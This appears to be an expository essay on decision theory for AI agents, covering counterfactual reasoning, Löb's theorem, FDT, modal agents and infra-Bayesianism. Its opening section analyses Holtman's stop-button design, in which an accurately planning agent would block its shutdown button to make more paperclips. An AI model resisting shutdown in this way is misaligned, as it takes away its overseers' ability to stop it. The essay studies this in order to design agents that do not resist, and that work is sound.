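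In the learning world, the agent records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning system turns this record into a function L, which estimates the probability of each next state given the current state and action. At every time step, the agent builds a planning world that starts in the current state and changes according to L. It finds the policy with the highest expected total reward there (usually with later rewards discounted) and takes that policy's next action in the real world.

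An ordinary planner makes its planning world as accurate as it can. One of Holtman's simplest changes is to end the planning world after a fixed number of steps, even though the real agent keeps running. The agent then has no reason to start projects whose benefits come only after that point.

His stop-button agent has a mode, either "go" or "stop". In "go", it takes the action it has planned. In "stop", it does nothing, and it stays in that mode permanently. Any of three events switches it to "stop":

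- someone presses the button;
- the agent has run for longer than a set time;
- its expected utility in the planning world exceeds a set limit, which is meant to catch a sudden increase in its power.

The planning world has no mode. If someone presses the button there, the simulated agent carries on as before.

Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips per step for 10 steps. It correctly predicts that someone will press the button after the third step. It could prevent this by using the first step to block the button.

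| | Paperclips in an accurate planning world | Paperclips in Holtman's planning world |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 30 | 100 |
| Block the button first | 90 | 90 |

An agent that plans accurately blocks the button, but Holtman's agent leaves it alone, makes 30 paperclips and stops. Its predictions about people are still accurate, and it is wrong only about what happens to it after the button is pressed. In Pearl's terms, the designers have intervened on the mode, by holding it at "go", as well as on the agent's actions.

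Holtman argues from this agent's construction that it has no direct incentive to protect itself from the button, since pressing the button does nothing in the world where it plans. He does not prove a theorem that the agent is safe. He does define a related property exactly, calling an agent indifferent to a variable in its planning world if setting that variable by hand to any value leaves the agent's expected utility unchanged. This holds for any variable that the agent's decisions can affect but that lies on no path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Holtman calls this almost a tautology and cites other work for detailed proofs.

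The indifference result applies only to a limited extent to the physical button, which is not a separate variable in the planning world but part of the general state of the environment, and that state affects rewards. Holtman notes that an agent in another of his designs might take apart its input terminal to make paperclips from the metal. He also accepts that an agent may have indirect reasons to control a stop button.

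The design also assumes that the hardware running the agent is protected from tampering, including by the agent. It assumes that the planning world does not use a learned model of the agent's own decision-making, and that L is a good enough approximation for all combinations of states and actions, including those that have never occurred.

Missing data is again a problem for that last assumption. Holtman describes a model that is just a giant lookup table, listing which state followed each state in the record. It could match every past observation while ignoring the agent's actions, so it would be useless for comparing those actions. He suggests that a preference for compact models, together with a large record and random exploration, will usually prevent this. The missing-data problem is especially clear in his oracle design, because its planning world always contains a blank screen that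 the real users never see.

### When someone has predicted the action

The main objection to intervention is that, as Pearl states, intervening on a variable can affect only that variable's descendants. A prediction made yesterday is not a descendant of today's action, so it stays the same when the agent supposes a different action, however accurate the predictor is.

Another invented bridge has ice instead of a fault. The night before the agent arrives, a maintenance crew runs an exact copy of the agent's program and salts the bridge only if the copy crosses. A crossing fails 1% of the time if the bridge is salted and 60% if it isn't. The payoffs are the same as before.

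Suppose the agent is certain that it will stay put, and so infers that the crew has not salted the bridge. Intervening on its own action leaves the ice in place, so the agent values crossing at 40 and staying at 50, and it stays. If it had been certain that it would cross, it would have inferred that the crew had salted the bridge, valued crossing at 99, and crossed. Either belief leads the agent to do what it expected to do, and intervention gives it no way to choose between the two beliefs. The objector complains that the agent that stays gets only 50 when a program that crossed would have got 99, even though the agent knows that the crew's copy always does the same thing as the agent.

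A causal theorist can reply that the agent's estimate is correct, because the crew has gone home and the bridge is icy. A crossing now would fail 60% of the time, and crossing in the hope of finding salt would be like forcing a barometer's needle up to keep a storm away. The theorist can add that an agent able to choose its program before the crew's visit should choose one that crosses, because the program is then a cause of the salting. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, and Stalnaker, as well as Gibbard and Harper, took it to show that rational decisions require causal or counterfactual reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

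The reply is convincing about the ice, but it helps little with an agent that could not choose its program in advance. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalizes an alternative, which is to leave all the mechanisms intact and change the background conditions instead. On this method, if the agent had crossed, something earlier must have been different, perhaps its program, and then the crew would have foreseen the crossing and salted the bridge. But the method does badly at the faulty bridge, where the earlier difference is the fault and the estimate goes back to 90%. Several different changes to the background conditions may also produce the supposed event, and the agent needs a way to choose among them.

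To get both bridges right, an agent would have to suppose that its program gives a different output everywhere it runs, including on the crew's computer, without also supposing that it has a fault. Intervening on the crossing cannot change the output of the crew's copy, because no arrow leads from the crossing to that copy.

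## Supposing that a known program gives a different output

At the icy bridge, an agent that supposes its program returns "cross" can suppose that the program also returns "cross" on the crew's computer. The crew then salts the bridge, and the agent crosses. At the faulty bridge, the same supposition leaves the fault as unlikely as before, because a fault is not a run of the program. The agent therefore gets the same answer as when it intervened on its action.

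Soares and Fallenstein argue for this kind of supposition with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that intervenes on its own move assumes the other program cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so the agent defects, and so does its copy. But the programs can't make different moves. An agent that supposes a different output for the program itself compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

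Cooperating can be the better choice even if the match is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The programs also don't have to influence each other. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one calculator's answer to a sum can be fairly sure what the other will give for the same sum.

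One of the agent's two suppositions is a logical counterfactual, meaning that it contradicts mathematics, yet the agent needs a sensible answer about what would follow from it.

### An agent that searches for proofs

An agent can try to work out what follows from a supposition by proving it, as mathematicians often do. Demski and Garrabrant describe such an agent choosing between a $5 and a $10 bill. It spends some time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y", where A() is the agent's program, U() is the universe's program, and x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The proofs are in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs and proofs.

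If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though taking the $5 really does yield 5 and taking the $10 really does yield 10. This follows from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a theory can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. A theory can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are trustworthy only when it can already prove the statement.

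Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5 to an agent that takes the $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In ordinary logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true too.
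5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true. This reasoning uses only the source code of the two programs, so the theory can prove it.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory can prove P.
7. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call P a spurious counterfactual. It is true, but its claim about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof is valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and describes an agent that receives its proofs from a malicious proof searcher. The agent checks each proof before acting on it, but this only protects it against invalid proofs.

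One possible fix is to search for short proofs first. In the simple version of the problem, the genuine proof that taking the $10 yields 10 is very short, so the agent finds it before any spurious one. But if someone replaces the universe's program with an equivalent one that is much harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer, while a spurious proof can bypass the complicated part. Uncertainty about the situation may not help either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent is 95% sure it faces the two bills, the same problem can occur within that 95%.

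Löb's theorem is also a problem for agents that don't search for proofs. The usual logics of knowledge include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. This principle has the same form as the theorem's premise. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow reflective sentences. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

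### Defying a proof about oneself

A more effective repair makes the agent do whatever it proves it will not do. Researchers call this the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". The agent works in three steps:

1. It looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, it looks for a proof of the utility that would follow.
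3. It takes the action with the highest utility.

Suppose this agent could prove that taking the $10 yields nothing. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10. Together, these prove that it does not take the $10. If the search in the first step is long enough to find this combined proof, the agent takes the $10. The theory can prove the result of this finite computation, so it would prove both that the agent takes the $10 and that it doesn't. If the theory is consistent, then, there is no spurious proof that taking the $10 yields nothing, and the agent correctly compares $5 with $10.

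The rule blocks the second step of the earlier argument. A proof of P would now make the agent take the $10, which would make P false, so the argument can no longer use Löb's theorem. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2014), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed that defying potential spurious proofs is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour for one class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs.

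The rule works by preventing the agent from learning too much about itself, which is an odd restriction to place on a good reasoner. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

An idealised version of the agent that can search through all proofs can also suppose something odd when it supposes that it takes the $5. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so some strange mathematical structures satisfy all its axioms but contain something that counts as a proof of a contradiction. In some of these, the agent takes the $5 because there is a "proof" that it won't. The agent may therefore be imagining a world where arithmetic appears to prove a contradiction. This does no harm when the agent is choosing between two bills, since the $5 bill is still worth $5 there, but it does in the Troll Bridge problem.

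The chicken rule is also hard to extend to probabilities, because an agent may be almost certain of its action without having proved anything. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a similar rule, under which an agent that is too sure of its action explores by taking a different one, but this brings back the drawbacks of exploration.

### Starting with the best outcome

Soares and Fallenstein describe another proof-searching algorithm, an attempt to formalise updateless decision theory. In that theory, proposed by Wei Dai, an agent chooses a whole policy without first updating on its observations. It evaluates each policy by supposing that its program selects that policy.

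The algorithm has a list of outcomes, from best to worst, and a list of policies. It starts with the best outcome and tries each policy in turn, looking for a proof that if the program selects this policy, this outcome will follow. If there is no such proof for any policy, it moves on to the next outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

In one of their examples, a researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a computer virus that would cost both of them $150 million. Paying the researcher $100 million deactivates it. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent that considers only the effects of its present action pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The algorithm begins with the best outcome, which is losing nothing. It can't prove that paying leads to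 that outcome, because the researcher would predict the payment and release the virus, but it can prove that refusing does, so its policy is to refuse.

This algorithm doesn't need a separate chicken rule when it reasons about itself. It acts on a proof only by adopting the policy the proof is about, which makes the supposition true. If the theory proves only truths, the proven outcome follows. The agent that took the $5 was vulnerable because it acted on a proof about what would happen if it took the other bill.

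The algorithm loses this protection when it evaluates a program other than itself. Suppose a program always returns "Low", and the outcomes for High, Med and Low are 3, 2 and 1. There is a proof that the program doesn't return Med, so there is also a proof that if it returned Med, the outcome would be 3. The algorithm may therefore recommend Med as the best policy, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

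The algorithm can also earn less because it is good at prediction. In a game by Vladimir Slepnev, an agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers sum to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor and writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. A less capable predictor might have done better, because the human would not have dared to write 9.

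The algorithm has limited scope even as an ideal. It needs a way to determine whether a statement has a proof, which no real computer can do in general. It also needs a proof that some policy leads to a definite outcome, and such a proof may not exist in a world with chance events.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem can also lead to good decisions. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against a copy with a trivial change. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

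FairBot is a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although it may seem that they could equally well both defect. Their code implies that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that there is such a proof, so each FairBot finds it and cooperates. This works even if the two are written in different programming languages. No opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates, provided that the formal theory FairBot uses for its proofs proves only true statements.

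FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, so with the payoffs above it gets 2 when it could safely have defected and got 3. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the unconditional cooperator.

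The second test needs a stronger theory than the first. PrudentBot defects against a program that always defects because there is no proof that such a program cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic itself cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore uses arithmetic plus an axiom that arithmetic is consistent for the second test. If it used plain arithmetic for both tests, it could not cooperate with its own copies.

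FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of modal agents, whose actions depend only on which statements about their opponents' behaviour can be proved. Provability logic, a kind of modal logic, gives a mechanical way to work out what any two of them will do. Barasz and colleagues regard provability as a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning. That seems right for reasoning about opponents, but FairBot's designers decided in advance what should make it cooperate, so it doesn't compare cooperation with defection. Barasz and colleagues also describe several obstacles to saying which modal agent is best.

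### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that hasn't proved what it will do may still have a good guess. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for turning such guesses into probabilities. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders in this imaginary market are programs that can use any strategy they can compute reasonably quickly. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

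A share in a statement such as "this digit of pi is a 7" pays $1 if the statement is true. If shares for digits too far out to have been computed yet kept selling for 50 cents, a trader could sell one for each new digit and profit without limit, assuming that 7 keeps appearing about a tenth of the time, as it seems to. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents. Once a statement is proved or disproved, its price moves towards $1 or zero.

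This gives an agent something to condition on. Before the agent has worked out its choice, "A() = 5" has a price well above zero, so the agent can estimate what it would get by taking the $5. Soares and Fallenstein had hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would help with logical counterfactuals, but also warned that conditioning on the program's output would bring back the problem of zero probabilities.

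The problem comes back because the market learns how the agent behaves. Suppose the agent faces the two bills repeatedly and nearly always takes the $10. The price of "the agent takes the $5 this time" shrinks towards zero. To work out what the $5 is worth, the agent divides the price of "it takes the $5 and gets $5" by this shrinking price. If the two prices are one ten-millionth and one millionth of a dollar, the agent estimates only a 10% chance that taking the $5 would get it $5. A trader could profit from this mistake, but only by a tiny amount per share. If the prices shrink quickly enough from one choice to the next, the total profit stays limited, and the rule against unlimited profits doesn't force the market to correct the ratio.

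Better self-prediction doesn't solve this problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that some predictors have hypotheses that cover universes containing agents that use those same predictors. Such an agent can have a consistent model of a world that includes itself, which is hard to achieve, but it still has to evaluate the actions it correctly predicts it won't take.

### Functional decision theory

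Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (2017) uses Pearl's method of intervention on a different kind of variable. An agent computes some mathematical function that takes its beliefs and observations and returns an action. The output of that function gets a node in the graph. Arrows run from it to the agent's action and to anything else that computes or predicts the same output, such as a twin's move or a predictor's forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relationship subjunctive dependence. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the output by hand and follows the arrows:

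FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is the graph, x is what the agent has observed, and E[V | …] is its expected utility under the intervention. The FDT inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that represents the agent's own output. The agent can refer to it without knowing its value.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the output also changes the likely forecast, so the expected payoffs are the same as with conditioning, and the agent takes one box.

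Functional decision theory differs from conditioning in the imaginary smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent that simply conditions on smoking chooses not to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, because the lesion doesn't compute or predict the agent's decision function.

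The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and also smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that even a causal decision theorist would treat the two cases differently if offered a binding contract. Before the predictor made a forecast, she would gladly commit to taking one box, but she would see no point in committing not to smoke.

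Functional decision theory also treats observations unusually. Suppose a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she can predict with 99% accuracy whether he will pay. Paying causes nothing good once he is in the city, so an agent that considers only the effects of paying keeps the money. The driver usually predicts this and leaves such agents behind. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent that would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $990,000 for an agent that wouldn't. Functional decision theory recommends paying, even after the agent has reached the city.

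All of this depends on the graph, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know how to construct it. They wanted to define an operation that updates an agent's beliefs to a world where a given logical statement is true, even if it is actually false. They couldn't, so their formula takes the graph as an input. Pearl explained how to learn causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

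Soares and Fallenstein had met the same obstacle when they tried to draw graphs for updateless decision theory. An agent would have to recognise its own algorithm when it was rewritten in another programming language. It would also have to know how its output affects programs that only correlate with it, including the decisions of agents that model it imperfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding the problem by having an agent imagine that it uses a different decision function, instead of imagining that its own function gives a different output. But a predictor bases its forecast on the function the agent really uses. To keep the forecast consistent with the imagined action, the agent has to suppose that its real function behaves differently, which is the original problem.

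They take some comfort from the fact that people can reason about unproved conjectures and notice when others are predicting them. This makes it likely that useful methods exist, but it doesn't show that there is a single correct graph to find.

### What the critics say

The philosophers Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill argue that functional decision theory gives terrible advice in some cases. In MacAskill's 2019 example, an agent must choose between two boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She has written a note explaining that she predicted Right, so there is a bomb in Left. Functional decision theory tells the agent to take Left anyway.

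Defenders reply that one should judge the whole policy. An agent that always takes Left will meet a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases, while an agent that always takes Right pays $100 every time. Left is therefore the cheaper policy unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. This is a good argument for building an agent that takes Left, if one builds it before the forecast. But MacAskill's agent already sees the bomb and could stay alive by paying $100. Whether the advice is absurd depends on whether a rational agent should still follow the best policy after learning that it is in the rare case where that policy kills it.

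Schwarz's example concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not have been born, so it recommends having them. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man exists whatever he now decides. A defender can answer that if father and son compute the same function, most sons who would decide against having children are never born, so they don't benefit from that decision. The disagreement is again about whether to treat a known fact as open when evaluating a decision.

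MacAskill also objects that it may be indeterminate which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators could be computing the same function and writing the answers differently, or they could be computing different functions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they are agnostic about what computations are, and that they speak of a shared function only to simplify the explanation. But the objection seems to me to be about more than wording, because their formula requires a definite graph, and an agent facing a predictor of this sort has to decide whether to draw an arrow in it.

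The critics also question how to measure success, as causal theorists do when one-boxers point to their winnings in Newcomb's problem. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) proposes judging a theory by how people would fare if an intervention such as education made a whole population follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure tells agents to maximise a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. Making people follow a theory is an ordinary causal intervention, so the measure itself doesn't require supposing an impossible output.

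### Whether anything follows from the impossible

Philosophers disagree about whether logical counterfactuals can be false. On the standard account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and so none where B fails, which makes the counterfactual true whatever B is. Philosophers call this view vacuism.

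*Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (Huang and Wen, 2026) illustrates vacuism with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had solved the impossible problem of squaring the circle. Under vacuism, it is true both that sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured if Hobbes had squared the circle and that we would have been surprised, although only the second claim sounds true. For an agent that knows its program will take the $10, "if it took the $5, it would get a million dollars" and "if it took the $5, it would get nothing" would also both be true. The agent could not use such claims to compare its options and would need another way to choose, which is what researchers who reject logical counterfactuals recommend.

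Timothy Williamson defends vacuism because it keeps the logic of counterfactuals strong, with rules that apply to every supposition. Opponents reply that it conflicts with mathematical practice, since a proof by contradiction starts from an impossible supposition and only some conclusions follow from it in an interesting way. A result by Rohan French makes the strength lost by rejecting vacuism look less serious. As Huang and Wen describe it, every theorem of the vacuist's logic can be translated into a theorem of the weaker logic by adding the condition that the supposition is possible.

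Daniel Nolan instead adds impossible worlds, where impossible things are true. He proposes that every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible one. Counterfactuals about possible events then work as before, but some counterfactuals about impossible events can be false. But impossible worlds need not obey any logical rules, so an agent that supposes it takes the $5 might not be able to infer even that it takes the $5 or the $10.

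Huang and Wen's new logic is meant to reduce this drawback by dividing impossible suppositions into two kinds. Gold necessarily has atomic number 79, but someone who supposes that it has atomic number 50 can reason logically about whether it would still be a metal. Huang and Wen therefore place this supposition in a world that obeys classical logic. Only outright contradictions, such as "P and not P", require worlds where logic fails.

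A selection function takes a world and a supposition and picks out a set of worlds. The counterfactual is true if its conclusion holds in all of them. If the supposition is logically possible, the function can pick only worlds that obey classical logic, so anything that follows logically from what would be true would also be true. If the supposition is a contradiction, the function may pick worlds where any statement can be true or false independently of the others. In an extended version of the logic, the function must always pick at least one world, so no counterfactual is true merely because no worlds were picked. Huang and Wen prove that both versions are sound and complete, meaning that the rules of each prove exactly its valid statements, and that an algorithm can decide which statements are valid.

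A program returning the wrong output might be the same kind of impossibility as gold having the wrong atomic number. "A() = 5" is arithmetically false, but it isn't a contradiction in the simple logic of "not" and "if" that Huang and Wen use, so an agent could suppose it and keep reasoning classically. But if the agent also kept the program's code and all the rules of arithmetic, it could derive a contradiction, so it would have to give up some of them. The logic doesn't determine which ones, because the selection function is part of the model, not the logic. In the icy bridge example, one selection function could pick worlds where the crew's copy also returns "cross" and the bridge is salted, while another could pick worlds where only the agent's own copy returns "cross" and the bridge is covered in ice.

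## Choosing without counterfactuals about one's own action

Some researchers conclude that an agent should never suppose that its own program returns a different output. They still have to explain how the agent can compare options when its program determines which one it will take.

### The robot that learns its own source code

Jessica Taylor, a critic of logical counterfactuals, imagines a robot that learns its source code, A, and believes it can choose between actions X and Y. It takes X. Later it runs A on the same observations, and A returns X. The robot remembers believing it could take Y. If that belief was true, there should be a possible world where the robot has the code A, makes the same observations and takes Y. But A's output on those observations is a mathematical fact, so that world contains a contradiction.

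Taylor wants to do without such worlds. Nobody has a good account of them, and she doubts that anyone could, because anyone who reasons about a contradictory world for long enough will find the contradiction. She still has to account for the robot's sense that it had a choice, and she considers two explanations.

Counterfactual nonrealism holds that if a robot takes X, there is no fact about what would have happened had it taken Y instead. There are only the actions it took and the observations it made. Before acting, the robot doesn't know what it will do, so it can use material conditionals to work out what follows from each action. It then takes the action for which it can guarantee the highest expected utility. Once the robot knows that it takes X, every conditional beginning "if I take Y" is trivially true and therefore uninformative.

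This view still has the problem of spurious proofs. An agent that becomes sure of its action too early can still reason its way to taking the $5, so it probably needs something like the chicken rule. The view also makes it hard for one agent to judge another. An observer with a faster computer may already have worked out that the robot will take X, and then such conditionals don't help the observer tell whether the robot chose well. A nonrealist could instead use conditional probabilities and treat them as basic, as Popper did. These can stay informative after the agent knows what it will do, but the rules of probability don't determine their values.

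Taylor came to prefer a view she calls policy-dependent source code. On this view, if the robot had taken Y on learning that its code was A, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B when it looked. The imagined world is then consistent. The spurious proof does no damage because it depends on what A returns, and the robot in that world doesn't run A.

The drawback is that the robot's choice now has implications for the past. If it had taken Y, its programmers would have written different code, and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this, although it makes decision problems harder to analyse. They are harder because what the robot sees when it inspects its code depends on its whole policy, not just on its earlier actions.

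A more serious worry is that the imagined world may differ from the real one in ways unrelated to the decision. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. The most likely worlds containing such code may be strange worlds where going right pays $100. The agent would then go right and get $5 instead of $10.

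Taylor replies that a logical counterfactual is even stranger, since the agent must imagine that a program built to maximise its winnings goes right. An agent that goes right is more likely to want something else, or not to be a maximiser at all. This is a reasonable point about which world is more plausible, but an agent that reasons from a plausible world can still choose the wrong direction. One could keep the change small by supposing code identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor objects that an environment could punish agents for having special cases in their code.

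### A model in which the choice is open

Someone who knows exactly how a noughts-and-crosses program will play can still ask what would happen if it played in the corner. She doesn't need to imagine an impossible world, because she is thinking about the board and the rules, which allow that move. Some people think an agent can reason about itself the same way. When it asks what would happen if it took the $5, it uses a simplified model that treats several facts as one: it takes the $5, its code returns "5", and its programmers don't regard this as a bug. On this view, an agent that is good at building approximate models needs no separate theory of logical counterfactuals.

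The obvious objection to this simplification is that if the agent knows its code and has time to run it, it can prove that it takes the $10. Adding this fact to the model produces a contradiction. So either the agent has to be uncertain about its own output, or something has to keep the proof out of the model.

Defenders of counterfactuals about an agent's own action leave the actual action out of the reasoning. To ask whether the floor would be wet if a vase had not broken, one first deletes the fact that the vase is broken and anything that implies it. Likewise, a planner can start a simulation from any state, and a difference from the real world's state does not make the simulation contradictory. Holtman's planning worlds work this way, and he assumes that they contain no learned model of the agent's own decision-making.

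This answers the objection about contradiction, but it doesn't settle which facts to delete, just as Huang and Wen's logic doesn't settle which worlds to pick at the icy bridge. Designers who want to steer an agent may welcome this freedom. But an agent trying to choose well needs a reason to prefer one model, and if it never crosses the bridge, it can't test the models' predictions about crossing.

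### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), it is for agents whose true environment may not fit any hypothesis they can consider, and for environments that can simulate an agent and treat it according to what it would do.

An example in *Infra-Bayesianism distillation* shows what can go wrong with ordinary hypotheses. The world consists of two bits, and an agent gives some probability to 00, 01 and 10 but none to 11. If the truth is 11 and the agent sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain of 10. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the first bit and leave the second completely open. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions in which the first bit is 1. The agent doesn't average over this set. It picks the policy that does best in the worst environment the set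 allows:

π* = argmax_π min_e E(U; π, e)

Here π is a policy, e is an environment, and E(U; π, e) is the expected utility of following π in e.

Used on its own, this rule takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent can't work out what the predictor forecast, so it considers both possibilities. One-boxing gets nothing in the worst case and two-boxing gets $1,000. Kosoy and Appel's remedy, for a predictor that is never wrong, is called the Nirvana trick:

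1. For each policy the agent could have, construct an environment with that policy written in as the forecast.
2. If the agent acts against the forecast, end the history and count the reward as infinite.
3. For each policy, find the environment where it does worst.
4. Choose the policy with the best worst case.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
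| Take both boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes one box. Because it plans for the worst, it never counts on getting the infinite reward, so the reward gives it no reason to defy the predictor. It also never has to ask what it would find in the box if it proved a perfect predictor wrong.

*Belief functions and decision theory* explains that the reward is infinite because a finite one may not be enough to rule out wrong forecasts about situations that are very unlikely or far in the future. The finite version gives the maximum ordinary reward at every later step, which makes the mathematics cleaner.

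Critics find the trick artificial. They argue that if the designer wants the agent to ignore the cases where the forecast is wrong, the designer could exclude those cases instead of giving them infinite value. The objection is fair in Newcomb's problem, where the agent does exactly what it would do by conditioning on its action and giving wrong forecasts probability zero.

The two methods differ on a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicted that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and conditions on it will refuse, because paying now gets it nothing.

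*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* analyses this case with a newer version of the trick. Each outcome has a loss between 0 and 1. Gaining $10,000 has a loss of 0, breaking even about 0.99, and losing $100 a loss of 1. The agent tries to keep its worst-case expected loss low. A branch in which the agent acts against the forecast gets zero probability instead of infinite reward, so it adds nothing to the expected loss. The remaining probabilities can sum to less than one, and the missing part represents the probability of a logical contradiction.

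| | Forecast: would pay | Forecast: would refuse | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent's best policy is to pay. In the two cells where the forecast is wrong, the contradiction arises only on heads, so the tails branch still counts. Crossing out whole cells would give the same answer here, but in the next case the answer depends on which branches remain.

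Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it forecasts that the agent, on seeing it full, will take that box alone. An agent with this policy gets $1,000,000. But the infra-Bayesian agent also considers an environment where the predictor makes the opposite forecast and leaves the box empty. The agent never sees a full box there, so it never acts against the forecast, and that environment keeps all its probability. The agent's worst case is therefore an empty box whatever its policy, so it has no reason to prefer one-boxing when it sees a full box.

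Errors by the predictor can fix this. Suppose the predictor still fills the box 1% of the time when it forecasts two-boxing. An agent that one-boxes on seeing a full box will eventually contradict that forecast. After 500 rounds, the branch where the predictor forecasts two-boxing retains less than 1% of its probability. The predictor's errors have much the same effect as exploration by the agent.

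According to a general theorem in the same post, policies that are optimal in the infra-Bayesian model are also optimal in the original problem, in the limit where the agent values later rounds as much as the present one, if the problem satisfies a condition called pseudocausality. This roughly means that every worse policy differs from the best one in at least one situation that can arise under the worse policy. The transparent-box problem violates this condition because an agent that would take both boxes never sees a full one.

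### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

Most of the theoretical guarantees concern regret, which is how much less an agent gets than the best policy would have got. If an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly and has the model above among its hypotheses, it can achieve low regret only by settling on taking one box. More generally, when an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a class of hypotheses, it does at least as well in the long run as the worst case allowed by any true hypothesis in the class. A true hypothesis that barely constrains the environment therefore provides only a weak guarantee.

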